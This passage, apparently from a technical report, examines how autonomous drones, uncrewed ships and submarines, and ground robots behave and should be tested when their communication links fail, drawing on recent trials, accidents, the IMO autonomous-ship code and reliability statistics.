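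*Anduril's YFQ-44A completes test flight with Hivemind from Shield AI* (Cranny-Evans, 2026) reports that the YFQ-42A flew for four hours with Collins' software, but a ground operator was involved. The YFQ-44A switched in flight from Shield AI's software, Hivemind, to Anduril's own, Lattice, which shows that two programs can take turns controlling one aircraft. Testers can also cut the link during such a switch. The program taking over needs the current task list, the other drones' claims and the time since the last command, and a test should check that it receives them.

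On 17 June the U.S. Air Force announced contracts to develop and produce the first generation of these aircraft, and a market in which six vendors will compete to supply mission software. A group might eventually contain aircraft running different programs. Two programs could divide tasks differently even if they use the same interface to the aircraft. Methods like DMCHBA would be especially vulnerable to such differences because they rely on every drone calculating the same plan.

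The flights have since become more ambitious. In September, Trevithick (2026) reported in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* that the General Atomics aircraft was flying with crewed fighters, but that real teaming trials were still to come. In early October, an F-22 pilot took control of a YFQ-44A in flight (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). In November, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that several of these aircraft had flown together for the first time, using Hivemind to practise long-range combat.

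These flights show that mission software can fly the aircraft, hold a formation and take direction from a fighter. The F-22 flight needed a working link, so it doesn't show what the aircraft would do without one. Shield AI (2026) claims that Hivemind works "where the datalink goes dark", but there appears to be no public result from a Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight in which testers cut the link and scored what happened. The Air Force may well have done such tests in secret.

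### Other recent trials

Other flights in 2025 and 2026 leave the same gap. In December 2025 Hivemind flew two of the US Navy's BQM-177A target drones off California. Shield AI (2026) describes the test as the culmination of several months' work, and NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command, called it the first such autonomous mission beyond the visual range of the remote-control operator. The drones could still have been in contact with the operator, because a radio link can reach much further than the eye can see.

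In Norway, Hivemind controlled a single Airbus DT25 drone that tracked another aircraft in what Defense Daily calls "permissive and degraded environments". The phrase doesn't specify what was degraded or by how much. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* covers a flight that comes closer to the problem of a split group. A V-BAT drone relayed messages between several Hornet drones while Hivemind managed their formation. Switching off the relay partway through would have been an easy way to test a split.

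The most useful numbers on broken communications currently come from simulations. Tests of the most realistic aircraft have produced announcements but no comparable numbers. Repeating the simulated tests with even a few cheap drones, and publishing the failures, would help to provide such numbers for real aircraft.

### Measures for a group

Testers can report that a group of drones "completed its mission" even if half of the drones did the same job. They therefore need to measure the group as a whole and keep a separate record for each drone.

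| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed at each level of communication | Share of achievable tasks finished on time, with all, half and none of the messages getting through, and with the group split |
| Duplicated tasks | Number of times a drone starts a task that another has already started or finished |
| Dropped tasks | Tasks that no drone attempted, although at least one could have reached them in time |
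| Breaches by any member | Share of runs in which at least one drone broke an individual or group limit |
| Time to agree again | Time from restored contact until every drone has the same task list and keeps it for a set period |

Testers need to count breaches across the whole group because small individual risks add up. If each drone has a 1 per cent chance of leaving its permitted area during a mission, and the chances are independent, a group of six has a 5.9 per cent chance of at least one breach and a group of 20 has an 18 per cent chance. Shared software makes the chances less independent, so several drones may breach a limit together.

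The measured time for drones to agree again must include a period in which their plan does not change. Lott and Honary found that, even with perfect communication, PI reached a complete plan in 97 of 100 attempts but kept it in only 70. The drones must also agree on a correct task list. If they all mark an unfinished task as done, they will agree quickly but leave the task unfinished.

Testers can't try every possible split. Six drones can divide into two parts in 31 ways, and 20 drones in 524,287. Messages may also get through in only one direction. Six drones have 30 one-way links between them, which gives more than a billion patterns of working and broken links. Testers can use a simulator to sample these patterns and vary how long each lasts, then fly only the splits that caused trouble.

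Each test also needs two comparison runs with the same tasks and threats, one with full communication and one in which every drone follows its ordinary lost-link routine. Testers can use the first to measure how much performance the group loses when links break, and the second to measure how much it gains by carrying on. A commander needs the second figure to decide whether giving the drones this extra freedom is worth the risk.

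## Ships and submarines that work alone for weeks

A ship or submarine weeks from port has nobody on board to change a blocked filter, and it usually has no other vessel to take over its task if it fails, as a drone in a group may have. A trial that cuts the link for an hour can't show how the vessel would cope with a month of small faults, encounters with other ships and growing uncertainty about its position.

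### What changes over weeks

On a crewed ship, engineers fix most faults before they become serious. If a ship needs one small repair every five days on average, it has only about a 1 in 400 chance of going 30 days without needing one. Designers of uncrewed ships therefore have to fit spare pumps, filters and computers that the vessel can switch to by itself. DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, a log of trials with a ship designed never to carry people, describes reliability at sea as the hardest problem left once the crew is gone.

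Surface vessels can normally use satellites to find and report their positions, but submerged submarines cannot. A submarine can send short acoustic messages to a ship or buoy within range, or it can surface. Surfacing takes time and energy, and it exposes the submarine to passing ships and to anyone looking for it.

The error in a submarine's estimated position grows between fixes. If the error is 0.5 per cent of the distance travelled, a submarine covering 133 kilometres a day at 3 knots will be off by about 670 metres after a day and 4.7 kilometres after a week. The error grows much faster if the water is too deep for the submarine's sonar to measure movement over the seabed. An undetected current of 0.2 metres a second would then carry the submarine 17 kilometres off course in a day.

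A run-time monitor that uses the vessel's own position estimate will have the same error as the vessel's navigation. Planners therefore have to leave a wide margin inside the real boundary or require a position fix every few days. Testers need an independent record of the true position, for example from acoustic beacons on the seabed, and the trial has to last at least as long as the longest planned gap between fixes.

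A missed report may be the operator's only warning of trouble. If a submarine reports every three days and develops a fault just after reporting, it could be 400 kilometres away before anyone starts looking for it.

### Decisions that nobody can check in time

The most common decision on the surface is how to avoid other ships. The international collision regulations of 1972 apply to warships as well as merchant ships. When two motor vessels meet head-on, both must turn right. When they cross, the vessel that has the other on its right must give way, and the other must hold its course and speed. An overtaking vessel must keep clear of the one it is passing.

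Suppose two vessels are crossing at right angles at 10 knots, each 4 nautical miles (7.4 kilometres) from the point where their paths meet. They will collide in 24 minutes unless one changes course. If the vessel that has to give way turns 30 degrees to the right immediately, it passes 2.7 kilometres from the other. If it waits 18 minutes before turning, it still avoids a collision, but it passes only 680 metres away and doesn't make its intention clear to the other ship's crew as the early turn would.

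Deciding when to act is harder for the vessel that should hold its course. It may act once it becomes clear that the other ship isn't giving way, and it must act once the other ship can no longer prevent a collision alone. Software that turns too early breaks the rule and may turn into the path of a ship that was about to give way. Trials don't test this decision if the other ship always gives way when it should.

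The rules require a lookout by hearing as well as sight. According to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships*, most autonomous navigation systems can't yet interpret sound signals or radio calls from other ships. A crew that radios its intentions to an uncrewed vessel may therefore get no response, even if the vessel's link to its operator works.

Time at sea is a poor test of how a vessel handles encounters with other ships, because it may meet few of them in mid-ocean, so testers need to stage the encounters. Five situations (head-on, giving way, holding course, overtaking and being overtaken), three behaviours by the other ship (correct, passive and wrong), two levels of visibility, and the presence or absence of a third ship make 60 cases. Testers can simulate them all with varied timing, then repeat some at sea with false ships added to the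 radar data. Some runs also need real boats, with crews ready to steer clear, because adding false ships to the data doesn't test whether the radar would detect a real wooden fishing boat.

The vessel also has to handle faults. Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026) reports that a T38, a small US Navy boat with two engines, deliberately ran on one engine for two days of an eight-day mission to save fuel and test its endurance. MARTAC, its maker, says the boat kept its station and continued to collect data. A failing engine is harder to handle, because the software first has to work out what is wrong, and a rope round the propeller may also affect the steering.

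Finally, the vessel may have to abandon its task. An *abort rule* sets the condition under which it must do so and the action it must then take. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani, 2020) describes a vehicle that compares the time taken to reach each waypoint with the time planned, then drops or reorders tasks if it is late. The rule has to take faults into account. A ship 1,500 nautical miles from port needs a little over six days to return at 10 knots, but more than ten at the 6 knots it might manage on one engine. If its abort rule assumes 10 knots, it could turn back too late.

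A submarine that aborts its mission often surfaces and calls for help. Surfacing is a poor choice in a shipping lane or off a hostile coast, and impossible under thick ice. A test should therefore trigger the abort rule at several points along the route, including the worst places to surface.

### How many missions without a failure

Suppose a navy wants to show, with 80 per cent confidence, that at least 90 per cent of 30-day missions will finish without a critical failure. As with the lost-link trials earlier, it needs enough successes in a row to bring 0.9ⁿ down to 20 per cent:

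*n* = ln 0.2 / ln 0.9 ≈ 15.3

That is about 15 missions, or some 460 vessel-days, without a single critical failure. (Strictly, 15 missions give 79.4 per cent confidence, so a navy that insists on 80 needs 16.)

The same reasoning works for hours or days of operation. If failures occur at a constant rate and none happens in a total time *T*, the rate is below −ln(1 − *C*)/*T* with confidence *C*. The numerator is about 1.6 for 80 per cent confidence and 3.0 for 95 per cent. The earlier figure for aircraft came from this formula, which gives a rate below about one breach in 330 hours, with 95 per cent confidence, after 1,000 hours without a breach.

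A single failure or a stricter requirement makes the trial much longer.

| Success rate to show | Confidence | Failures in the trial | 30-day missions | Vessel-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 0 | 16 | 480 |
| 90% | 80% | 1 | 29 | 870 |
| 90% | 95% | 0 | 29 | 870 |
| 99% | 80% | 0 | 161 | 4,830 |

A good vessel can easily fail such a trial. A vessel that completes 95 per cent of its missions fails half as often as the requirement allows, but it has only a 44 per cent chance of completing 16 in a row. Testers should decide beforehand what they will do after one failure, because otherwise they may be tempted to explain it away.

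Testers also have to define a critical failure beforehand. In a trial of unattended operation, a remote reboot should count as a failure. If an operator restarts a frozen computer by satellite, the ship may sail on and the mission may look successful, but without the link the computer would have stayed frozen.

Four vessels sailing at once could complete 480 vessel-days in four months. Splitting that time into shorter trips could miss faults that take weeks to develop. If the daily chance of failure grows in proportion to the time since departure, as it might with a slowly clogging filter, a 10-day trip carries only a ninth of the risk of a 30-day one. Testers would then need about 1,380 vessel-days of 10-day trips to get the same evidence. Under the same assumption, four 60-day missions without a failure would be enough, but testers could rely on so few only if they had good evidence of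 how the risk grows.

### Engine runs, component tests and simulation

Component tests can replace some of the time at sea. Suppose the vessel has ten essential parts and each passes sixteen 30-day runs on a test stand. If the parts fail independently, these runs are statistically as good as sixteen successful missions by the whole vessel, and testers can run all the stands at the same time. However, the calculation assumes that nothing goes wrong in the connections between the parts and that the test stand is as hard on the parts as the sea.

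In the defence act for fiscal 2021, Congress barred the US Navy from starting development of large uncrewed surface vessels until engine systems had run for 720 hours, or 30 days, without human intervention or maintenance. NAVSEA, the Navy's ship-buying command, reported in *U.S. Navy Achieves Significant Engine Testing Milestones for Large Unmanned Surface Vessel* (2024) that an engine passed only if it had no fault that would have needed maintenance during 30 days at sea. The first 720-hour run that NAVSEA announced followed 100 hours of preliminary testing.

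NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program* (2024) reports that six teams had passed by late 2024, and concludes that propulsion systems were mature enough to power an uncrewed ship for 30 days. Statistically, though, one success in one attempt shows, with 80 per cent confidence, only that at least 20 per cent of such runs would succeed. Treating the six different systems as identical raises that figure to 76 per cent.

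Even that assumes there were no failed attempts. The last test, a 30-day run, took place between 19 June and 5 September, a period of 78 days. Preparation could easily explain the difference, but any run that engineers stopped and restarted would have to count as a failure in this calculation.

The last run was also in Utah, hundreds of kilometres from the sea. An engine on land doesn't roll, take in salt spray or draw cooling water through an intake that seaweed can block. The runs are useful evidence about engines, but they don't test the steering, sensors or navigation software.

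Defense-Aerospace's *Congress Wants Navy Drone Ships Built With No Crew Option for MASC* describes a further requirement in a draft of the fiscal 2026 act, which would bar construction contracts for medium and large uncrewed vessels unless the contracts require an operational demonstration of at least 720 continuous hours without repairs or maintenance. The demonstration could therefore come after the Navy signed the contract, whereas the 2021 law required the engine runs before development began.

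Simulation saves the most time in software testing. At 100 times normal speed, a simulator can run 460 days of missions in under five days, and testers can include far more encounters and faults than a real voyage would. Some software faults appear only after a long run. A clock that counts milliseconds in a 32-bit number returns to zero after 49.7 days, so a program that handles this badly could pass every 30-day test and fail on day 50. But a simulator reproduces only the kinds of wear, weather and sensor error that its designers put into it.

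### What the main programmes have shown

In 2025 the US Navy merged its programmes for large and medium uncrewed surface vessels into one, the Modular Attack Surface Craft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026). The Navy wants these ships to cross oceans and deploy for weeks, carrying weapons or sensors in containers. Most of the public evidence on whether they could do this comes from earlier prototypes.

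| Vessel | Run | Human involvement | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea Hunter | San Diego to Hawaii and back, announced in 2019 | Escort crew boarded briefly to check machinery | Not stated |
| Nomad, an Overlord ship | 4,421 nautical miles, Gulf Coast to California, 2021 | 98 per cent autonomous; manual control through the Panama Canal | Not stated |
| Defiant | 1,100 nautical miles in five days, 2025 | Nobody aboard; escort and remote commands not stated | Not stated, but reliability changes followed |
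| T38 | Eight days in the Pacific, 2026 | Described as autonomous | None reported |

The figure for Nomad comes from the Pentagon, which had reported 97 per cent for a similar voyage by another Overlord ship, Ranger, in 2020. These percentages are hard to interpret because two per cent of a 30-day mission is more than 14 hours, and people are likely to take over at the most difficult moments. A more useful report would list each intervention, the reason for it and what the ship would have done otherwise. Overlord produced four ships for about $370 million and ended in December 2021 with a final demonstration.

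Sea Hunter's brief boardings matter for the same reason. Even if the escort's crew only looked at the electrical and propulsion systems, a ship on its own would not have had that inspection. The Navy still uses Sea Hunter and its sister ship Seahawk for experiments. In 2026 it planned to pair a medium uncrewed vessel with an aircraft carrier's group, according to Defense Daily's *Navy To Test Unmanned Tailored Force Pairings With Roosevelt Strike Group* (2026). That would be a good test of working with a fleet, but a weaker test of endurance if the other ships could send over a repair party.

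DARPA's Defiant is the most direct attempt to remove the crew completely. The ship is 55 metres long, has no living space, and is supposed to operate for up to a year without human intervention. DARPA had expected it to begin a demonstration lasting several months in spring 2025, but it did not set out until September. It sailed from Washington state to California in five days and spent a week in trials at Port Hueneme, where it docked and undocked by itself and took on water through a refuelling hose with nobody aboard. It then covered another 1,000 nautical miles and reached Long Beach at the end of the month.

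Engineers spent the winter making changes to improve Defiant's reliability. The ship returned to the water in February 2026, and in late March DARPA was still running acceptance trials of its navigation and machinery software. DARPA's log doesn't list what went wrong, and the voyages in it cover a very small part of a year. The five-day passage and the T38's eight days together make up less than 3 per cent of 460 vessel-days, and the two vessels are too different for their results to be properly added together.

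There is less public evidence for submarines. The Navy's Orca, which Boeing builds, has had trouble reaching the trial stage. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that it was at least three years late and at least $242 million, or 64 per cent, over its original cost estimate. The Navy blamed the delays on "contractor challenges and supplier issues" in a budget document quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2025). It also added a vehicle for testing and training.

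The GAO later reported that the delays might stop Orca from becoming a regular Navy programme, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Says Navy To Merge MUSV and LUSV Programs*. A Pentagon spending plan has since confirmed a move away from Orca (Defense Daily's *Spending Plan Outlines How Navy Seeks To Expand UUV Production*). These problems mostly concern building and buying the submarine, so they are weak evidence of how well it would work alone.

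Australia ordered dozens of Ghost Shark submarines from Anduril in September 2025, for A$1.7 billion, but there appears to be no public figure for how long one has operated unattended. The same is true of Manta Ray, a DARPA submarine that Northrop Grumman tested off southern California in early 2024. Those tests covered its propellers, steering and buoyancy system.

Manta Ray poses an extra test problem because it can anchor itself to the seabed and hibernate to save energy. To show with 80 per cent confidence that it wakes properly 99 per cent of the time, testers would need 161 successful wake-ups in a row. If each sleep lasted a month, testing one vehicle would take more than 13 years. Testers could use much shorter sleeps, but then barnacles and corrosion wouldn't have time to jam anything.

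### The drone-boat accidents of 2025

Two accidents in California in the summer of 2025 involved small, fast boats on short trials, but they exposed faults that could equally affect a longer mission. The first happened on 23 June in Channel Islands Harbor, where support boats were towing uncrewed ones out to sea. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson as saying that one towed boat received an "inadvertent command" that started its engine. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention, and the Navy halted the activity for a safety review.

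Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives more detail, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026). The boat was a GARC, built by BlackSea Technologies and running autonomy software from L3Harris. Crews were supposed to leave that software off until the boats were well out to sea. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that released the safety lock, and the autonomy mode came on.

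In that mode the boat had to stay 80 metres from every other object. It was still tied to the towboat, so it could not keep that distance unless the towline was longer than 80 metres. It sped up and slowed down, then swung from side to side in front of the towboat, whose captain had no way to take control. After the towboat capsized, the drone turned back towards it at speed, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain steered his boat between the two, and a third boat picked up the towboat's captain. The episode lasted three minutes.

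The response was to add a physical button to block accidental commands and to display the boat's mode more prominently. L3Harris said the operator who made the mistake was not its employee.

The second accident happened in July, during a Navy test off the California coast. Reuters reported that one boat stalled and that, while officials were trying to fix a software problem, another hit its starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Saronic had built one of the boats and BlackSea the other. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of a black boat approaching a drifting grey one at high speed.

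An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mixture of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. This seems to mean that programs failed to exchange information correctly. None of these accounts gives a lost radio link as the cause, and the problem in the harbour was a command that the boat received. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment, so the explanation for the July collision rests on one unnamed person. According to Dawn's version of the story, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit afterwards paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million.

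If the source is right, both accidents happened at the connections between components, which tests of individual components leave out. A boat and its autonomy software could each pass their own tests and still fail when combined. Testers should therefore try the complete system in every condition it will meet, including under tow, tied to a dock and lifted by a crane, and send it wrong commands in each condition.

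The collision also casts doubt on stopping as a safe response to a lost link, because a stopped boat is still an obstacle to other vessels. A boat travelling at 30 knots that detects it from 200 metres has only 13 seconds to avoid it. A trial should leave a stopped boat (an unoccupied target will do) in the path of a moving one and vary the speed, direction and wave conditions.

### The civil code for autonomous ships

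Civil shipping now has international guidance on these problems. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July and is voluntary, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026). IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032. The code applies to cargo ships and excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service.

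Under the rules in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), each ship needs an *operational envelope*, which describes what it can do and under what conditions, including where it will have communications coverage. If it can't stay within the envelope, it must enter a *fallback state* that its designers defined and assessed in advance. The fallback must avoid harm to people, other ships and the environment. Designers may need to provide several independent fallback states, and it must be possible to test how the ship enters and leaves each one.

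The ship's systems have to monitor the quality of the connection and respond if it degrades or fails, but they have to enter a fallback state only "when necessary". A ship approved to navigate by itself could therefore carry on after losing contact. If communication is lost after a security incident, however, the ship should enter a fallback state and stay there until it has a secure connection again. The code sets no time limits or reliability figures, so each ship's flag state has to agree them with the applicant.

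Some provisions of the international safety code for autonomous ships are hard to apply to a ship out of contact. The ship should notify its remote operators when it enters a fallback state, but it can't if the link has failed. The code also requires that a human master always be responsible and have the means to intervene when necessary. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, a legal analysis of the draft text, Friedman (2026) argues that requiring human oversight seems to contradict the code's definition of autonomy. The fallback state partly resolves this, since people approve the ship's behaviour before the voyage, but during a long loss of contact the master is responsible for a ship he or she can't command.

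The code also calls for simulation, component, integration and whole-system tests, and for remote operators to take part in realistic trials before certification. Ships must keep enough data for at least 30 days to reconstruct their actions, including decisions made by software. A navy that adopted this minimum for a 60-day mission could lose the first month's records before the vessel returned.

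## Ground robots that lose their operator

A ground robot that loses its link can stop and wait, but it loses its link more easily than an aircraft because its antenna is usually only a metre or two above the ground. The places where the signal fails, such as narrow streets and the far sides of hills, may also be bad places to stop.

### Why links fail sooner on the ground

Suppose an operator's antenna is 2 metres above the ground and a 10-metre building stands between the operator and a vehicle 3 kilometres away. If the vehicle is a robot with its antenna 1 metre above the ground, the building blocks the direct path wherever it stands. The building would block the path to an aircraft at 1,000 metres only if it stood within about 24 metres of the operator.

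Open ground weakens the signal too. Some of the signal reflects off the ground, and at long range the reflection largely cancels the direct signal. For antennas at heights *h*₁ and *h*₂ and a wavelength λ, this starts to dominate at a distance of about

*d* = 4π*h*₁*h*₂ / λ

Doubling the distance between a vehicle and its operator cuts the received signal power to a quarter at short range, but to a sixteenth beyond a certain distance. At 2.4 gigahertz (a wavelength of 12.5 centimetres), that distance is about 200 metres for a ground robot with its antenna 1 metre above the ground, and 20 kilometres for an aircraft at 100 metres. Beyond 200 metres, raising the robot's antenna to 2 metres would extend its range by about 40 per cent.

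A robot's range in an open field is a poor guide to its range in a town, and standard tests measure the two separately. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Response Robot Radio Communications Line-of-Sight Range* (2021) measures the greatest distance at which an operator with a clear line of sight can still manoeuvre the robot and use its cameras. A companion ASTM test (2021) covers range without a line of sight. Remley and Koepke describe an early proposal for both kinds of measurement in *Standard Radio Communication Test Method for Mobile Ground Robots*, and they tried it at a robot exercise in Texas in November 2008. These range tests help predict where a robot will lose its link, but they don't measure what it does after losing it.

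### The Uran-9 in Syria

The best-known military figures come from the Uran-9, a Russian robot the size of a small tank with a 30-millimetre gun. *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018) traces them to a conference talk by Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* places the conference in St Petersburg from 3 to 6 April 2018, so the robot's Syrian trials happened before then.

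Anisimov reported 17 losses of control lasting up to a minute and two lasting up to an hour and a half. Among low-rise buildings, operators could control the robot from an average of only 300 to 500 metres away, although its designers had intended a range of up to 3 kilometres. At that range, the control vehicle is itself likely to come under fire, according to The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria*.

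The published accounts agree on the number of losses, but they all seem to come from the same talk, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Bendett himself adds the caution "if true". Task & Purpose reported a contrary claim, via the defence publisher Jane's, that the robot had shown "high performance" in Syria, but this doesn't rebut the specific figures. The figures are probably genuine, because a Russian military researcher had little obvious reason to invent such embarrassing results.

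The accounts don't say how many hours the robots operated, so we can't calculate a failure rate. "Loss of control" could include a computer fault. The National Interest's *Russia's Uran-9 Unmanned Ground Vehicle Is in Trouble* infers that the robot simply stopped, but calls the meaning unclear. If every loss lasted as long as the figures allow, the 17 short ones would total 17 minutes and the two long ones three hours. A routine that handled only the short losses well would have left the robot without command for most of that time.

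### Satellite links in Ukraine

A satellite link avoids many obstacles on the ground, but it depends on whoever runs the satellites. On 14 October 2026 Ukraine's military command reported that drones using Starlink terminals had begun losing connection above 160 kilometres an hour, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). The next day the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 kilometres an hour, and a day later it rose again. Western media cited sources who attributed the restrictions to the Trump administration. An enemy can also interfere with the service. The South China Morning Post's *Russia deploys powerful jammers to disrupt Starlink in war against Ukraine’s drones* (2026) carries a Reuters report from July on Russian efforts to do so.

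Both reports concern aircraft, so they can't show how often Ukraine's ground robots lose contact or what the robots do next. A robot travelling at 20 kilometres an hour would have stayed below both of October's speed limits. But a complete cut in the service would affect robots at any speed, and they couldn't restore the link by driving somewhere else.

### Driving with a delay

Delay can make a robot impossible to drive before the link fails. A robot moving at 5 metres a second with a round-trip delay of half a second travels 2.5 metres from when its camera records an obstacle to when a command can first take effect. The operator's reaction time adds to that distance.

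Steering suffers in a less obvious way, because the operator keeps correcting an error that the robot has already started to fix. Suppose the operator turns the robot at a rate of *k* times the heading error on the screen, and the total delay is τ. The heading error θ then follows

dθ/d*t* = −*k* θ(*t* − τ)

The robot starts to overshoot when *k*τ, the operator's correction rate multiplied by the delay, exceeds about 0.37, and its swings keep growing when *k*τ exceeds about 1.57. An operator who corrects at half the error per second would overshoot with a delay above 0.74 seconds and lose control above 3.1 seconds. An operator who corrects more gently can tolerate a longer delay, but the robot then needs more room to straighten out. In the earlier DECISIVE tests, drone video arrived almost 8 seconds late with a concrete wall in the way, which would make it useless for steady driving.

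Operators can steer slow robots with poor video. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) describes an operator who steered a four-legged Spot robot through fog for almost ten minutes using compressed pictures sent once a second. The detour led to six finds. Later in the same run, the operator tried for 200 seconds to steer another Spot down a flight of stairs but failed because the link kept dropping. These were single attempts at different tasks, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the link.

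### Where stopping goes wrong

Stopping after losing contact with the operator works well on a fenced test site. The robot needs no map or navigation, only brakes that hold on a slope, and an engineer can walk over and restart it.

A robot driving at 30 kilometres an hour with a 5-second timeout covers 42 metres after losing contact before it reacts, and about another 9 while braking. If an operator was steering by hand, the robot may follow an old steering command for those 42 metres. With a two-stage timeout like PX4's, it could slow to walking pace after half a second without contact and stop only if contact didn't return.

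On a public road, the danger comes from other vehicles. A driver travelling at 60 kilometres an hour needs about 48 metres to stop, assuming a 1.5-second reaction time and firm braking. If a robot has stopped around a bend where the driver can see only 40 metres ahead, the vehicle will hit it.

A robot that stops under fire is an easy target and may block the vehicles behind it. If it stops whenever it loses contact, an enemy with a jammer also has some influence over where it stops. A robot that halts among enemy forces for an hour and a half, as a Uran-9 may have done, could well be captured or destroyed before its operator regains control.

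### What the other routines demand

A robot that doesn't stop has to detect obstacles and judge the ground by itself. Each alternative adds further requirements.

| Routine | What the robot needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Back up along its track until contact returns | An accurate record of its path, and a way to detect changes along it | The way back has closed, or the cause of the loss isn't local |
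| Drive to a place with a known strong signal | A map of signal strength as well as terrain | The signal has changed since the robot measured it |
| Continue to a rally point | A map good enough to plan a route it may never have driven | The map is out of date, or the rally point is no longer safe |
| Drop a relay radio | Signal measurements before the loss, a working release and enough space | The relay lands badly, runs out of power or blocks the passage |

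A robot that loses contact can retrace its route, which is attractive because it has already crossed that ground. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), on the robots of a team led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes a wheeled robot that explored a limestone mine and retraced its steps after 10 minutes out of contact. At 1.2 metres a second, a robot could travel 720 metres in that time. It might then need another 10 minutes to get back, so its operator could hear nothing for 20 minutes even if the routine worked perfectly.

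In the run with the foggy tunnel, a trap door shut behind a Spot after it had walked through, and the robot detected the change and marked the passage as blocked. A robot can also be stranded if it wrongly concludes that its way home is blocked. *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* (Kottege, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes a sensible safeguard against this. When a robot failed to get through somewhere, the software normally removed that connection from the map. If a robot had driven it before, the software kept the connection but heavily penalized it, so that the robot would use it only if it had no better route.

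Backing up also relies on the robot's estimate of its own position. The same Spot later slipped on a rock and fell, and its position estimate failed so badly that it mapped a long, winding corridor that didn't exist. A robot in that state should stop, because it can't follow a stored track if it can't locate itself on it.

The software in *An Addendum to NeBula* can also send a robot to the nearest place where the signal was at least 100 times stronger than the noise. The robot resumes exploring when its backlog of unsent data falls below 200 kilobytes. If the backlog hasn't shrunk after 60 seconds, the robot tries a strong-signal point closer to the base. This method suits cases where walls or hills block the signal, but the robot needs a time limit on its search in case the radio is broken or jamming covers a wide area.

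Robots have to drop their communication relays before the link fails, especially if a person gives the order. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes robots that dropped relays when a person told them to. Kottege and colleagues wrote software to drop relays automatically when the signal weakened, but didn't use it in competition because a relay could have blocked a narrow tunnel.

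A cheaper precaution is a second, slower radio with a longer range. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments CTU-CRAS-NORLAB* (2021) describes how operators used small backup radios to recall robots that had gone beyond the main network. A slower radio can do this because an order to return needs far less data than live video.

Every routine also needs a final step for a robot that can't free itself. With the software described in *An Addendum to NeBula*, a robot that detects it is stuck resets its route planner and tries a wiggling motion. If nothing works, it notifies its supervisor and waits for instructions, which can't arrive while the link is down. Retrying without a limit can damage the robot. Kottege and colleagues' tracked robots burned out motors on several occasions because the software kept spinning a track that had lost its grip.

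### Robots underground with little contact

Teams tested many of these designs in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots that explore underground. In the September 2021 final, eight teams sent robots into a purpose-built course of tunnels, urban rooms and caves in Louisville, Kentucky. Each team had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, such as backpacks and heated mannequins, and only one person could command its robots. Teams earned a point for each object they identified and whose position they reported to within 5 metres.

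That scoring rewarded robots for working out of contact, but only if their reports eventually reached the base. Biggie and colleagues' robots headed back towards radio range once they had three unreported finds, or after five minutes of exploring with at least one. Kottege and colleagues' robots could bid for the job of carrying data back, so a robot could keep exploring while another delivered its reports.

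The two best teams, CERBERUS and that of Kottege and colleagues, each found 23 of the 40 objects. Biggie and colleagues' team came third with 18. Its robots got close to 25 objects, but they located one too inaccurately and failed to report six that the onboard software had missed. The supervisor received information about three of those six but was too busy to notice it. The other three were in places without contact, so no person could correct the software. The robots never reached the other 15 objects, mainly because of narrow passages, slippery ground and stairs.

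This team therefore lost at most a few points directly to lost links, and far more to difficult terrain. But its robots had contact across most of the area they explored, which was better than the team had expected, so the run tested isolation less severely than the contest's name suggests. The scoring also didn't penalise a robot for stopping somewhere dangerous, as long as reports of its finds got through.

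### Taking away the operator's commands

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports a controlled experiment of twelve 30-minute searches on an outdoor site in Brisbane, with 16 objects in each. An expert operator could direct the robots in six of the searches, but in the other six the operator launched them and could then only confirm what they found.

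The teams found 90 of 96 objects (94 per cent) with direction and 81 (84 per cent) without it, although the run-by-run results for the undirected teams add up to only 79 within the time limit. Seven objects of this difference came from a single pair of runs, in which the directed robots found 14 and the undirected ones seven. An added obstacle had narrowed a passage, and the undirected robots struggled to reach the area beyond it. In the other pairs, the robots did almost as well without direction. The average doesn't show this pattern, so a ground trial should report every run, especially those in which a robot got stuck.

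The researchers recorded two safety events with direction and three without, too few to show a difference. The events included a fall into a ditch, a robot getting caught on equipment and another pulling at temporary fencing. A safety observer followed each robot and could stop it.

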